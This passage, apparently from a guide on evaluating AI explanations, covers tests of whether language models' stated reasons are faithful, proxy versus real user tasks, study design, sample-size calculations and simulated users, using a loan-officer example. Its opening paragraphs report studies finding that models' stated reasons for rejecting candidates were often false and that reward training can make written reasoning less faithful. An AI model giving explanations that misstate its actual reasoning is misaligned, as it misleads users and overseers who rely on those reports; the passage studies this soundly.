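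Rastogi (2026) tested individual reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* A model chose among short profiles of films or people and named what was missing from one it had rejected, such as the date of a director's death. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and had the model choose again. In one group of three models, the missing fact moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not significant in a second group of models, or when the first group chose from six candidates instead of four.

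In his strongest result, from a test with six candidates, a sentence irrelevant to the stated reason affected the model's choice more when he added it to the profile criticised in the explanation than when he added it to one the explanation had not mentioned. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A lender could catch such errors by comparing the stated reason with the applicant's file.

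Other researchers test the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *RFEval* (2026) inserts a different line of reasoning and checks whether the model's position changes. It also requires the original reasoning to be consistent with the answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites RFEval's finding that training with rewards can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy holds up, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the change. Another common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model says it used the hint, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered at most four models each.

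A single test run is weak evidence, because the same model can give a different answer and explanation when asked the same question again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes existing tests on this point and adds that asking for an explanation can make a model perform worse. Anyone who wants to use a model's stated reasons for a task should therefore test that model on that task, several times per case, with the wording that users will see.

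### Three levels of testing

Once an explanation has passed these checks, someone has to decide how realistic the user study should be. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Loan example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Real task, real users | Loan officers decide on applications | Whether decisions improve |
| Simplified task, lay people | Online participants use the explanation to predict the model's output | Whether people can follow the explanation |
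| No people | A program counts the reasons in each letter | Whether the letter meets a formal standard, such as a maximum length |

The simplified task is called a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the explanation is meant to support. Researchers use proxy tasks largely because professionals are hard to recruit. An article on AIhub describes the logistical problems of a study that took fraud analysts away from their normal work. The same researchers began their next project, on matching papers to reviewers, with proxy tasks and proxy users.

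*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the real one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal was above a certain percentage of fat. The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and explanations.

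| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Accuracy on the proxy task did not differ between the explanations, so the results did not show that similar meals helped people more when the AI was wrong. Preferences also reversed between the tasks. People who judged the meals themselves preferred explanations based on ingredients, although they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them.

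Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 further participants judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision probably made them study the explanations more closely. Thinking aloud is therefore a poor way to learn how people will behave at work, though it works well for finding out what confuses them.

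The experiment covers one topic and two explanations, so it shows that proxy tasks can mislead but not how often they do. A designer who followed the preferences from the proxy task would have picked the better explanation, but only by luck. Proxy tasks are still useful for rejecting an explanation that nobody can follow, but an explanation that passes one also needs to be tested on the real decision.

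### Designing the study

Suppose the lender wants to know whether an explanation helps officers judge applications. It should randomly assign officers to three groups, all of which see the same files and scores:

- One group gets no explanation.
- One gets a meaningless explanation that looks like the real one, such as an attribution with its bars shuffled.
- One gets the real explanation.

The difference between the first and third groups is the explanation's behavioral value. If the second group improves as much as the third, the explanation's content probably didn't cause the improvement. The lender shouldn't use the meaningless version outside a study, even if it works.

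The files must include cases where the model is wrong. For a study of model repair, Stumpf and colleagues advise three errors in 20 cases, because people who see many mistakes may stop trusting the model altogether. They were unsure whether to tell participants the model's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. It is better to give the real accuracy on the cases in the study. If participants are told 95% but the model is right 85% of the time, those who rely on it too much may only have believed the instructions.

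The lender must also decide whether officers record an opinion before they see the score. In 20 of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an opinion first. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but it can also change the result. In the study with the overpriced apartments, seeing the model's calculation did no harm to people who had already priced the apartments themselves. The lender's study should use whichever procedure the officers will use at work.

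Finally, the study should measure the action itself. For officers, this means whether they rely on the score appropriately. For refused applicants, it means whether they make the suggested change and then get the loan. For developers, Stumpf and colleagues recommend comparing models that people repaired with and without explanations, since a repaired model may have improved for other reasons. Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance irrelevant for auditors, who need an accurate understanding of the system. Questions about trust and satisfaction are worth adding, mainly because they can reveal people who mistakenly feel they understand the model.

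### When participants and researchers keep different scores

An otherwise well-designed study can misjudge its participants if it rewards them by one rule and analyses their answers by another. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) criticise this practice in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*.

Suppose a study pays participants by the scoring rule used earlier, in which approving someone who defaults loses four points and approval is worthwhile only if the chance of default is below 20%. In one group of applicants, 30% default, so a sensible participant refuses them all. The researchers count how often each decision matched what the applicant would have done. By that measure, the sensible participant is right about only 30% of the group, while someone who ignored the points and approved everyone is right about 70%. An explanation that helped people see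 the risk would therefore appear to make their decisions worse.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of decisions made with AI advice. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that the researchers could score, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. Many of the others paid a flat fee, which gave participants no scoring rule to follow.

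Participants also need enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. The participants know how accurate the model is, but not how often flights are late. They will guess different rates, and the researchers can't tell a bad guess from bad reasoning. Only ten of the 39 studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

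A study with these faults can still show that an explanation changed people's decisions if it chose at random who saw the explanation, but it can't show that they reasoned badly. The simplest remedy is to tell participants the scoring rule and use the same rule in the analysis. A lender that isn't sure what a default costs can instead ask officers for the probability of default and reward them under a rule that scores honest estimates best. It can then use those estimates to work out what the officers should have decided for any assumed cost of default.

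### How many people the study needs

Small studies miss real effects. Suppose officers make the right decision 70% of the time, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 75%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which researchers call 80% power. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

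The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% levels. But decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a careful officer tends to be right on many files. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation that lies between people. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 20 decisions, the lender must multiply the total by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

This gives about 2,430 decisions per group, or 122 people judging 20 files each. If each person judged 40 files, the lender would still need about 92 people per group. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and 20 files per person, it would need about 300 people per group.

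Many published experiments are smaller. The last column below gives the smallest rise that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the same correlation of 0.05 and realistic starting levels of accuracy:

| Comparison | People per group | Decisions each | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's planned study | 122 | 20 | 5 points |
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 80 | 20 | 7 points |
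| Cau and Spano, loans | about 48 | 8 | 10 points |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals, with and without explanations | 65 and 19 | 24 | 10 points |

Lai and Tan had enough participants to detect the effect of their heatmaps, which raised accuracy by about ten points. Cau and Spano found no significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because they could easily have missed a benefit of five points.

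Treating every decision as independent can also produce false positives. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations raised accuracy on the real task from 68% to 74%, with a p-value of 0.02. They appear to have counted all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If answers from the same person had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12, which isn't significant. However, they report that repeating the experiment gave the same main results. The comparison between 63% and 48% doesn't have this problem, because it is between the same people's answers under the two kinds of explanation.

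Measuring reliance takes even larger samples, because the lender can see whether people reject wrong advice only in cases where the model is wrong. If the model is wrong in three of 20 cases, the lender would need about 570 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often people reject wrong advice. Detecting the average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis, 0.09 standard deviations, would take about 1,940 people per group. Few lenders have that many loan officers. A lender with 30 officers can have each of them work both with and without the explanation, on different files, which removes much of the variation between people, but it should still expect to detect only large effects.

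### Simulated users

Given these numbers, researchers may want to use programs instead of people. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues trained an algorithm on the information in explanations, without any data from people. Its results partly agreed with human decisions. Such an algorithm can show whether an explanation contains enough information for a task, but not whether people will get bored or misread a chart.

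Language models are easier to set up because they can read the same screen as a person. Guo and colleagues used one as the auditor in their test of internal features, and another study had GPT-5 mini rate plans for refused loan applicants. Neither study compared the model with people doing the same task, so it is not known how far the results apply to people.

CoAX simulates how people think. Rawshan and colleagues listened to 20 students think aloud while predicting an AI's output, and identified four strategies. For example, some students added up the bars in an attribution chart, while others recalled similar cases. The researchers turned each strategy into a program with a limited memory that fades over time. They then collected predictions from 335 online participants, who each completed 72 test trials, and found the strategy and settings that best fitted each person.

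The simulated participants were right about as often as the real ones across the kinds of explanation, with a correlation of 0.988. The researchers had fitted the simulation to those same people, which makes the close match less impressive. CoAX also assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three machine learning stand-ins did. But on a measure that penalises additional adjustable settings, the best stand-in scored better than CoAX for signed attributions (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better), although the paper marks CoAX as the winner there too.

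CoAX is more useful for diagnosing why an explanation fails. When participants saw how important each input was but not which way it pushed the result, 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted a strategy that ignored the explanation. An average accuracy score would not have shown this. A designer could then show which way each input pushed the result and test the new version on people.

CoAX's predictions about new designs need more caution. In its simulations, users with signed attributions predicted the AI better as the number of inputs rose from one to nine, but in the apartment experiments, people found the clear model with eight features the hardest to predict. The tasks differed, but a program that adds up nine bars without effort may well underestimate how hard this is for a person. CoAX also covers only the proxy task of predicting an AI's output, and the CoAX paper warns that firm conclusions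 still require real user studies. Simulated users can help a designer discard poor drafts and decide what to test, but they can't show that an explanation improves decisions.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

A failed test is most useful when it points to the step that went wrong. Some explanations fail because of what they leave out. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) note that lay people often assume the inputs in a counterfactual are the ones that mattered most. They suggest adding a feature attribution to correct this, but have not yet tested the combination with users.

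| Sign of failure | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the explanation names doesn't change the output | The explanation is false | Checking it against the model |
| The reasons change between runs or near-identical cases | Random sampling, or reasons that count almost equally | Checking stability |
| No explanation improves decisions, even in a large study | Users already have the useful information | Estimating the value of information |
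| A meaningless explanation works as well as the real one | Users follow the model more without using the content | Estimating what users are missing |
| Users follow more right advice and more wrong advice | The explanation is equally convincing in both cases | Finding something that looks different when the model is wrong |
| Users predict the model well but decide no better | The explanation serves the proxy task | Naming the decision |
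| Users can't say what the reasons refer to | The units are unfamiliar or too fine | Choosing the units |
| Users overlook an obvious oddity in the case | Details of the model distract them | Choosing the amount and order |
| Users think a counterfactual names the main reasons | They fill in what it leaves out | Choosing the amount, by adding the main reasons |
| Users understand the explanation but do nothing | They can't or may not make the change | Naming the possible actions |
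| Users make the suggested change and the model still refuses them | The change affected other inputs, or the model changed | Calculating recourse |
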